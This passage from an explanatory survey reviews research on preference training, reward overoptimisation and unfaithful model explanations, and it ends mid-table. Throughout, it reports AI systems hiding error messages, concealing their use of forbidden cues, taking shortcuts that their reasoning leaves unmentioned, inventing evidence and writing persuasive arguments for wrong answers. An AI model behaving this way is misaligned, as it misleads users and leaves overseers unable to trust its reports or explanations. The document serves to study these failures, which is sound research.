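where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If quality peaked at 16 drafts, for example, all of the gain would be gone by about 4,200. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

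Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also showed that regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise could not lower the gold score, and they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart.

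Later work found similar curves with other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as robot-control models draw more candidate actions, the selected actions are increasingly those whose scores are too high. Choosing randomly among high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

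The fall is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on imperfect proxies in many small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They give a geometric explanation. An agent can at first improve on both the proxy and the goal, but when it reaches the limits of its environment it has to change direction, and the new direction may be bad for the goal. Something similar could happen with explanations. Early training might remove confusion and contradictions, which improves both accuracy and appeal, until the only changes left are ones that make explanations more appealing but less accurate.

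The amount of human feedback also limits the possible improvement. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simplified model the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. So beyond a certain point, more optimisation is pointless without more data. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and the best gain at each M fitted the square-root rule closely. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly under either rule. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%.

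Researchers also disagree about when to call the result *reward hacking*. Khalaf and colleagues use the term for any decline past the peak. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it only when a proxy correlates with the goal under the original system's behaviour, but optimising the proxy achieves the goal less well than that system did. In the example with three outputs, best-of-16 meets only the looser definition, because average quality is still slightly above where it began. Best-of-100 meets both definitions.

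A more basic problem with using these curves for explanations is that they don't show how far human approval departs from accuracy. The gold model stands in for approval, so the curves show only how far a reward model departs from what people would approve. Gao and colleagues name the gap between approval and accuracy as their main limitation, and mention raters who choose options that only *appear* to match what they want. More data and larger reward models could make a reward model match approval exactly without bringing approval any closer to accuracy.

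### Identical letters from different systems

Suppose two lenders' systems refuse the same applicant and send the same letter: "We refused because your income is too low." One system applied the income rule and the other used the applicant's postcode. A rater who sees only the application and the letter has to give both systems the same score, so the rater can't favour the one whose letter is accurate. The same is true of any score computed from this text alone, including a reward model's, however large the model is and however much data its developers use.

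The score can, however, favour an unfaithful letter over a faithful one. In the earlier example, the reward model gives the postcode system's letter 0.3 if it states the real reason and 0.7 if it cites income. Preference training will push the system towards the income letter. In principle, training could also make the system start deciding by income, and the letter would then be faithful. But if the training signal is only the letter's score, it doesn't push the system to change its decisions, because the income letter earns 0.7 either way.

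One might object that a developer has many letters to compare. Over thousands of applications, the postcode system will refuse people with high incomes at certain addresses and approve people with the same incomes elsewhere. Its letters will have to give strange reasons for these decisions or contradict one another, and either would be evidence of how it really works. Even a single letter may contain clues, if systems that use the income rule tend to cite exact figures and the others tend to be vague.

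The objection is correct, and it explains why tests on related inputs can detect unfaithful explanations. But ordinary preference data doesn't use this evidence. Raters compare texts written for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each text separately. Adding up a thousand such scores cannot reveal that letter 12 contradicts letter 640, because no step compares the two. Clues within a single letter do affect its score, but the postcode system can learn to cite exact figures too once training rewards them. If two systems make the same decisions and write the same letters for every input anyone tries, the letters contain no evidence about which system is which. Only a new kind of input or an examination of the systems' internal workings could then tell them apart.

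### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. An AI system produces some outcome s with a true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator has beliefs about which outcomes could have produced o, written B(s | o), and values the observation at the average

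V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all outcomes s.

Training on the evaluator's comparisons then favours systems with a high average V rather than a high average G. The evaluator *overestimates* an outcome when V is above G and *underestimates* it when V is below G.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a system that training favours with the one that is truly best. The favoured system shows *deceptive inflation* if its V and the average overestimate are both higher, and *overjustification* if its true value and the average underestimate are both lower. Neither definition requires intent. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, and the truly best system is not among those that training favours, any favoured system that is not truly best must show at least one of these faults.

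For deceptive inflation, their example is an assistant that installs graphics software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the error is hidden, since hidden faults are harder to fix, while an untouched system is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried the installation. The empty log is then worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is better than −5, so training rewards hiding the error. The user would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training favored showing the error. Similarly, the income letter leaves out the postcode, and most readers are not suspicious enough to mark it down for that.

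In the overjustification example, the user has the opposite attitude and would prefer a short log. An assistant installs another package, and by default the log stays empty when this succeeds. Suppose the user values a success with an empty log at 10 and a success with a long, detailed log at 9. If the user sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 30% chance that the assistant did the work, they will rate the quiet success at 3, so training favours the long log. The user then knows what happened but gets a slightly worse result. A lender's system could make a more serious error of this kind by replacing a good but complicated estimate of risk with a crude rule that is easier to justify in a letter.

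Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose according to their beliefs, apart from random noise, and call this assumption optimistic. In their model the failures come from what evaluators can't see, so reasoning more carefully about the same log would not necessarily prevent them. The failures disappear if evaluators know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly, because they could then work out its average results without a log. That supports the objection about evidence from many inputs, but few raters know a system nearly that well.

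Training that accounts for what the evaluator cannot see may also help. When Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations, the system learned the best action in three, whereas standard training had failed in all four. In the fourth, the system still hid error messages. A successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the system had suppressed them, so it could not learn from the user's comparisons that one way of succeeding was worth less than the other.

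## Preference training and a model's account of its own decisions

A reward model given only the text can favour an explanation that omits the real reason for an answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether real reward models do this, and whether language models become less faithful when developers use the reward models' scores to select or train them. Other experiments have measured faithfulness under different kinds of training, which helps separate the effect of approval from other causes.

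### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

Ferreira and colleagues put a useful cue in the prompt, told the model not to use it, and then checked how the answers changed when they took the cue out.

In the first task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes an instruction not to use the solutions in a "math book", which has solutions to two problems, including the one the model has to solve. In the comparison version, the solution to an unrelated problem replaces the useful solution.

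In the second task, the model fills a blank in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. In one sentence, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The sentence doesn't indicate the toolmaker's gender, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The comparison version replaces "toolmaker" with "person".

The model's chain of thought serves as its explanation. A larger language model checks whether the chain mentions using the solutions or relying on a stereotype.

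Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, used the forbidden solutions even before Ferreira and colleagues trained it further. It solved 74.8% of the problems when the solution was in the prompt and 56.7% when it wasn't. Only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned the solution, so they left out the reason for most of the 18-point difference.

### What the reward model prefers

Ferreira and colleagues had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 of the maths problems. One gave a wrong answer, one gave the right answer and openly used the solution, and one gave the right answer without mentioning the solution. A public reward model with 27 billion parameters then scored all three. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones on average. When the prompt included the instruction not to use the solutions, right answers that mentioned them scored lower than those that didn't.

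This penalty is reasonable given the evidence the reward model has. A response that openly uses the solution has broken an instruction, and a careful human rater would mark it down too. But neither the reward model nor the rater can penalise undisclosed copying, because it looks like honest working. A model that can't solve the problem therefore gets its best score by copying the answer and writing a derivation that seems to lead to it.

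Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model for best-of-16 selection. In the published version, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations mentioning the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Most of that rise in accuracy probably didn't come from extra copying. Best-of-16 also raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the useful solution was missing, and the advantage of having it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The reward model can evidently identify many right answers by itself.

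The pronoun task is better evidence that selection can favour using the cue. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence named a profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it said "person". Mentions of stereotypes also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, but less than half as much as stereotyped answers.

### Unfaithful explanations after training

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. For each training prompt, they sampled ten responses and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred text and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected text. They did this separately with the 27-billion-parameter reward model and a smaller 8-billion-parameter one.

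They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, the explanation didn't mention the cue, and the answer changed when they removed the cue. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper. "Single" means one answer, written by choosing the most likely text at each step, and "majority" means the most common result among 16 sampled answers.

| Unfaithful explanations | Maths, single | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
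|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.4% | 27.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| After DPO, 27-billion reward model | 24.8% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| After DPO, 8-billion reward model | 28.3% | 35.8% | 13.7% | 12.4% |

The rate more than doubled in one case and hardly changed in others. Differences of less than about 8 points on the 254 maths problems, or 6 points on the 315 pronoun sentences, are within two standard errors. Only four of the eight comparisons therefore show a clear rise, and two of those barely exceed those thresholds.

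For the published version, Ferreira and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. The rate for pronouns under majority voting was 14.1% before training, 25.0% after training with the larger reward model and 9.8% with the smaller one. The difference between the reward models therefore remained, and preference training doesn't always make explanations less faithful. Ferreira and colleagues point out that reward models differ in what they penalise and how strongly.

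The measure also counts some changes that happen by chance. Before DPO, the model's single answers were stereotyped in 60.3% of sentences that named a profession and 55.6% of those that said "person". The difference is about 5 points, but 13.7% of explanations counted as unfaithful. The profession must therefore have moved the model *away* from the stereotype in at least 9% of sentences. Some of these changes may be overcorrection, since the prompt warned against bias. Others probably happened because changing any word in a prompt can change the answer. Such chance changes also inflate the count of unfaithful explanations.

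Comparing overall accuracy with and without the cue avoids this problem, because chance changes in the two directions tend to cancel. Under majority voting, the advantage from having the maths solution grew from 26.4 points before DPO to 33.6 with the smaller reward model and 33.3 with the larger one. The published version adds Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half the size, and its advantage grew from 17.8 points to 39.2 and 39.6 respectively. At most 0.3% of the explanations mentioned the solution in any of these cases. This is the paper's strongest evidence that training can increase a model's use of a cue without a matching increase in disclosure.

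The explanations hardly ever mentioned the solution to begin with, so this result doesn't show a model becoming less open. Mentions were common enough on the pronoun task for a drop to be visible. With the smaller reward model, the share of single answers that mentioned stereotypes fell from 26.3% to 15.1%. But it fell almost as far, from 14.3% to 3.9%, when the sentence said "person" instead of naming a profession, so the model may just have learned to talk less about gender stereotypes. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable on this task, and often reported stereotypes that the researchers didn't find in the text.

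In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses the pronoun in a sentence about a dental assistant who tells a patient that "she" or "he" will soon start the procedure. When the sentence said "person" instead of "dental assistant", the original model chose "he", calling it the traditional default. With "dental assistant", it chose "she" and said that explaining things is typically associated with female speakers. After DPO, the model still chose "she", but said this was because formal English often uses "she" for a person of unspecified gender. That claim about English is false, so the explanation is probably neither correct nor faithful, but it contains no stereotype for a rater to object to.

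The reward scores in these experiments favoured right answers as well as acceptable explanations, and copying the forbidden solution is an easy way to get a right answer. So some of the extra copying might have occurred even if the developers had rewarded only right answers.

### Telling the reward model when the cue mattered

Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the reward model the evidence it lacked. For each response, they sampled another response to the prompt with the cue removed. If the two answers differed, they added a note to the reward model's input flagging the original response as based on forbidden information. In a narrower version, they added the note only when the original answer matched the cue and the other answer didn't. Two identical texts could now receive different scores if only one depended on the cue.

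They then repeated the DPO training with the new scores. These results are also from the first version of the paper.

| Unfaithful explanations after DPO with flags | Maths, single | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion reward model, any change flagged | 29.1% | 34.6% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 27-billion reward model, only changes from the cued answer flagged | 25.6% | 34.3% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
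| 8-billion reward model, any change flagged | 25.2% | 33.5% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| 8-billion reward model, only changes from the cued answer flagged | 22.0% | 29.9% | 12.4% | 4.4% |

The flags lowered the rate in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. On the pronoun task, they usually brought it below its level before training, but in maths under majority voting, every rate stayed above the original 27.6%.

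The method for deciding what to flag may explain why it worked less well in maths. The model solves more than half of the problems without the useful solution. If it copies an answer but the comparison response is also right, the copied answer isn't flagged. If it works out an answer honestly but the comparison response is wrong, the honest answer is wrongly flagged. Ferreira and colleagues sampled only one comparison response per training prompt. Sampling several would have reduced both kinds of error but taken more computation.

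The flags also did little to make the maths explanations more open. Under majority voting, fewer than 1% mentioned the solution, with or without flags. On the pronoun task, mentions of stereotypes did increase with the larger reward model, from 7.2% to 19.0% when Ferreira and colleagues flagged any change. Fewer cued answers may satisfy a developer who wants a model to stop using a cue, but someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs the explanation to mention the cue.

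Best-of-16 selection improved too. With the larger reward model, the narrower flag closed 39% of the gap between selection with and without the maths solution, and 65% of the corresponding gap for pronouns. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it closed 65% of the maths gap and 75% of the pronoun gap. The note had little effect when the researchers attached it to every response, so the improvement came from marking the right responses, not from the note's wording.

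The remedy works only for cues that someone has thought to remove. A lender who suspects that its system uses postcodes can change the postcode and flag refusals that turn into approvals. If nobody suspects the postcode, the reward model receives no flag and the income letter keeps its high score. In a small trial with 300 questions about software, the flags helped the maths-trained models only slightly and inconsistently. All of these results come from two small Llama models, and from prompts that forbade what an honest explanation would have to mention.

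### Penalising the reasoning itself

The reward models in these experiments penalised an explanation as part of a whole response. Developers can also directly penalise a model's written reasoning for describing bad behaviour, and Google once did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was applied to the text of the model's reasoning.

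Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

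Anyone who monitored this run by reading the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

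### Training on right answers alone

Disapproval of a model's explanations may encourage it to leave things out, so rewarding only its answers might leave the explanations faithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment that tested a version of this idea.

The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were considerably longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

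The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy for the models to need their written reasoning. They therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding it for right answers, and expected it to rely more on what it wrote. Faithfulness, measured by how often the model mentioned the hints it used, at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a harder science test. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training.

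Rewarding a model for right answers neither encourages nor discourages it from mentioning a hint. Writing out its reasoning may help the model solve hard problems, which could explain the early improvement in faithfulness. But crediting the professor for the hint doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, so this training would not keep improving faithfulness.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, and in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong option. In one example, a model was asked what increases the risk of cancer and was given a hint that pointed to fish. It wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

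The reward in this experiment depended on the chosen answer, not on whether anyone found the argument convincing, so human approval is not the only cause of unfaithful explanations. A model that has learned to write reasons before its answers may keep writing them when something else determines the answer. Approval can make this worse, as it did in several comparisons by Ferreira and colleagues.

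Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were artificial. Real questions don't usually come with planted hints, and on harder tasks a model may be unable to leave out its real reasons.

### Concealment at each stage of training

Developers usually combine several kinds of training, so a finished model doesn't show which of them affected its explanations. Dhoot could compare the stages because the developers of OLMo-3, an open language model, released a version from each. The first version had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned from example responses (supervised fine-tuning), the third had gone through DPO, and the last had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

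Dhoot chose 100 exam questions that the model could usually answer, planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of data attached to each question, and collected 20 responses per question from each version of the model. Dhoot then used a language model to judge whether each response followed the hint and, if so, whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

| Version of OLMo-3 | How often it followed the hint | Concealment among responses that followed it |
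|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | About 10% | Highest, but mostly a formatting effect |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 43%, the lowest rate |
| After DPO | Slightly less often | Above 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | The lowest rate | About the same as after DPO |

The first version's high score for concealment means little because in 85% of these cases the model produced extremely long text, often repeating the question, and never discussed the hint.

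After supervised fine-tuning, about half of the responses that followed the hint worked out the right answer, pointed out that the planted one was different, and then gave the planted one anyway. After DPO, the model no longer pointed out the conflict. In 42% of cases it silently altered a number, dropped a minus sign or changed a step so that the working led to the planted answer. In 63% it reinterpreted the question to make that answer seem right (some responses did both). A reader would probably find either kind of response more convincing than one that contradicts itself, although the self-contradictory response is more faithful. Another language model estimated these percentages, and Dhoot checked them by reading examples.

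The rate of concealment could have risen after DPO partly because the model stopped following the hint in some cases where it had disclosed it. Suppose 200 responses followed the hint after supervised fine-tuning and 86 of them (43%) concealed it. If DPO taught the model to ignore the hint in 28 of the cases where it had disclosed it and changed nothing else, 86 of the remaining 172 (50%) would conceal it. But the altered numbers and dropped minus signs suggest that the content of the reasoning also changed.

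Dhoot also compared responses with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced unfaithful behaviour by 11 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 13 after reinforcement learning, because it helped the model catch bad hints. After DPO, unfaithful behaviour was 2 points higher with reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance.

A smaller test on 60 science questions gave a similar pattern with more uncertainty. Dhoot studied one family of models and one simple kind of hint, and did not vary the preference data, so the results can't show which feature of that data mattered or whether readers' tastes contributed. The results fit Anthropic's finding that rewarding right answers has a limited effect on faithfulness. The last stage made OLMo-3 better at resisting the hint, but when the model followed it, the reasoning was about as likely to conceal this as it had been after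 DPO.

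## Preference training and convincing arguments for wrong answers

Preference training can also make a model better at defending its answers without improving the answers. Its explanations for wrong answers are incorrect, whether or not they faithfully describe how the model reached them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a form of preference training. Gao and colleagues had measured its results with a reward model, but Wen and colleagues used people.

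### Correctness, human ratings and training scores

The study separates three kinds of reward: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score used in training, which imitates that person's judgment. Wen and colleagues expected this score to have the same weaknesses as people's judgments. A model that learned to exploit the score might therefore mislead people too, even though no person had rated its outputs during training.

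The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had learned from arguments written by people. They then trained it separately with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages and a general one that imitated the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots.

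In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote Python solutions to competition problems. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The training score therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators.

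For each task, people then judged the models' outputs on 250 problems, from before and after training, without knowing which model had written each output. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

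### More approval and more mistakes

Training made people approve more outputs in all three set-ups, but correctness hardly improved.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

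The first two rows show roughly where the extra approvals went, because approving another wrong output adds a mistake and approving another right one removes a mistake. For every 100 programs, people approved about 14 more than before and made about 14 more mistakes, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On the reading task, by the same calculation, people approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right answer with the general reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the task-specific reward. These figures assume that correctness stayed the same, but a change of a point or two would barely affect them.

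So people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with the task-specific reward they were wrong more than half the time. In the study by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, LLM judges had simply become readier to accept whatever they read.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the evaluators' additional mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes when judging the model's output after training than before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

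Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate them on 160 of the problems. These models did become more accurate, and approval of their wrong outputs rose much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect training score caused the effect, rather than further training alone.

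### Tactics in arguments and programs

The reading model had invented and selectively quoted evidence even before preference training, but it did so badly. For one question, it had to say whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens. The original version quoted a passage about how happy everyone was, and an evaluator noticed that this didn't rule out robots. The trained version quoted a passage that mentioned "beyond the stars", and an evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. In another case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because an invented quotation "directly states that Park's disguise was so good".

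The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to catch. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and false causal steps in its reasoning were harder to find. Training thus removed the signs that readers use to catch a bad argument without changing the answer.

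Wrong programs changed in a similar way. After training, they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people found them hard to follow and relied more on tests. Many passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The trained model's program still looked better to the evaluator because the original model's program failed the first test the evaluator tried. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The programming model wrote no explanations, so only the reading task directly concerns persuasive arguments.

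### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training on the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage. The language model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which, according to GPT-4o, left out information needed to answer roughly 87% of the questions. Because the language model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check answers against the passage, training could improve little except the arguments.

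Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern without human evaluators. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full passages to both the reward model and the language model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

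They repaired only the reading task with the general reward model. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. This might have encouraged convoluted programs, but they doubted that it explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left the passage out of the reward model's input, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that common training software also shortens inputs, and that they had never prompted or explicitly rewarded a model for deceiving anyone. Chandna and colleagues objected that Wen's team hadn't mentioned these choices in the paper. They also pointed out that judges in the earlier research the paper drew on had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

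Real raters often approve things they haven't checked, so using a reward model without the passage is defensible. But a developer has no good reason to hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary preference training misleads people, and better evidence about what happens when the reward can't depend on correctness. The human evaluators did have the passage, and the trained model's wrong arguments still fooled them more often.

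The evaluators could not have read the whole passage. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The models were also small and are now old.

In the repaired experiment, the model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody tested whether its arguments for those wrong answers convinced people. Accuracy could have risen while the remaining errors became harder to spot, and a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed.

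### Training to satisfy a customer

A model can also learn to please people by making claims without regard for their truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech "bullshit", and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in language models in *Machine Bullshit*. The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated shop, an assistant knew the features of three products, while a customer saw only the prices and had to ask about everything else. A larger language model played the customer and judged the service right after the conversation, before finding out whether the product was suitable. Training rewarded the assistant for this immediate satisfaction.

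The table shows how often the assistant, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test. The assistant's information therefore supported 73% of such claims before training and 39% afterwards.

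The model might have lost track of the facts, or it might have stopped reporting them. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether each statement was true and recorded the probability p that it gave to "true". They compared this with its claim to the customer, y, which was 1 if it said the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

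BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the probabilities, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that always stated the opposite of what it judged true would also score near 0, because systematic lying depends on the truth. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it could still judge correctly. The probability of one answer is a rough measure of what a model represents internally, but it supports their reading better than a count of false claims would.

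An LLM judge also found more claims without evidence, more vague qualifiers and more flowery language without substance. The largest increase, 57.8%, was in *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an adviser might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, with other kinds of assistant, each form of misleading language increased by only 8% to 10%. Human raters hardly agreed with one another about these categories, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Paltering is still a useful category because checking each sentence for factual errors won't catch it.

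Training models to win over simulated audiences has produced similar results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win sales, votes or social media engagement. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models rewarded for an LLM judge's approval could learn to produce outputs that also misled stronger judges.

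### Training to change beliefs

Persuading people is different from pleasing them, since someone can enjoy a conversation that doesn't change their mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested training language models for persuasion in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them.

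The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they then used best-of-n to choose from at least 12 drafts, selecting for predicted belief change rather than approval. For the open models in the second experiment, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For commercial models such as GPT-4o, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less.

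Persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims, true or false, and selection increased this number. Falsehoods themselves don't seem to have caused the gain, since a model explicitly told to invent information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy was apparently a by-product of choosing replies that contained more information. A language model did most of the fact-checking, but its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

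In the same study, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently after the initial stage of text prediction, but the researchers couldn't see how, so these differences can't be attributed to preference training.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning for persuasion had a much larger effect on newer models. Their test used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror that reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims that went beyond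 it. The reward was the change in the juror's reported probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

With a juror who began at 10%, the smaller model raised the juror's probability by 49 points before training and 86 points afterwards, close to the maximum of 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model also invented claims in simulated conversations about houses and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

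Inventing and distorting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. Inventing evidence may have helped the models persuade here, though it apparently didn't in the political study. One possible reason is that the juror here was a language model, while the participants in the political study were people.

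Wei and colleagues also asked the trained models whether their own invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying these claims as false, especially when they were still playing the prosecutor, even though the claims became easier to identify. The models may therefore have made some of the false arguments because they failed to recognise what the evidence supported, rather than through anything like deliberate lying.

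### Preference training that improves correctness

These results don't show that preference training must reduce correctness. Best-of-16 made maths answers more accurate in Ferreira and colleagues' study, and reading accuracy rose in the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' study. In both cases the reward model had the information it needed to recognise at least some right answers.

The simulated shop provides a closer comparison because the researchers changed only what the customer knew when rating the assistant. In one version of the training, the customer gave the rating before learning whether the product met the requirement, and in the other, afterward. The researchers then had 200 real people shop with the two trained assistants.

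| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
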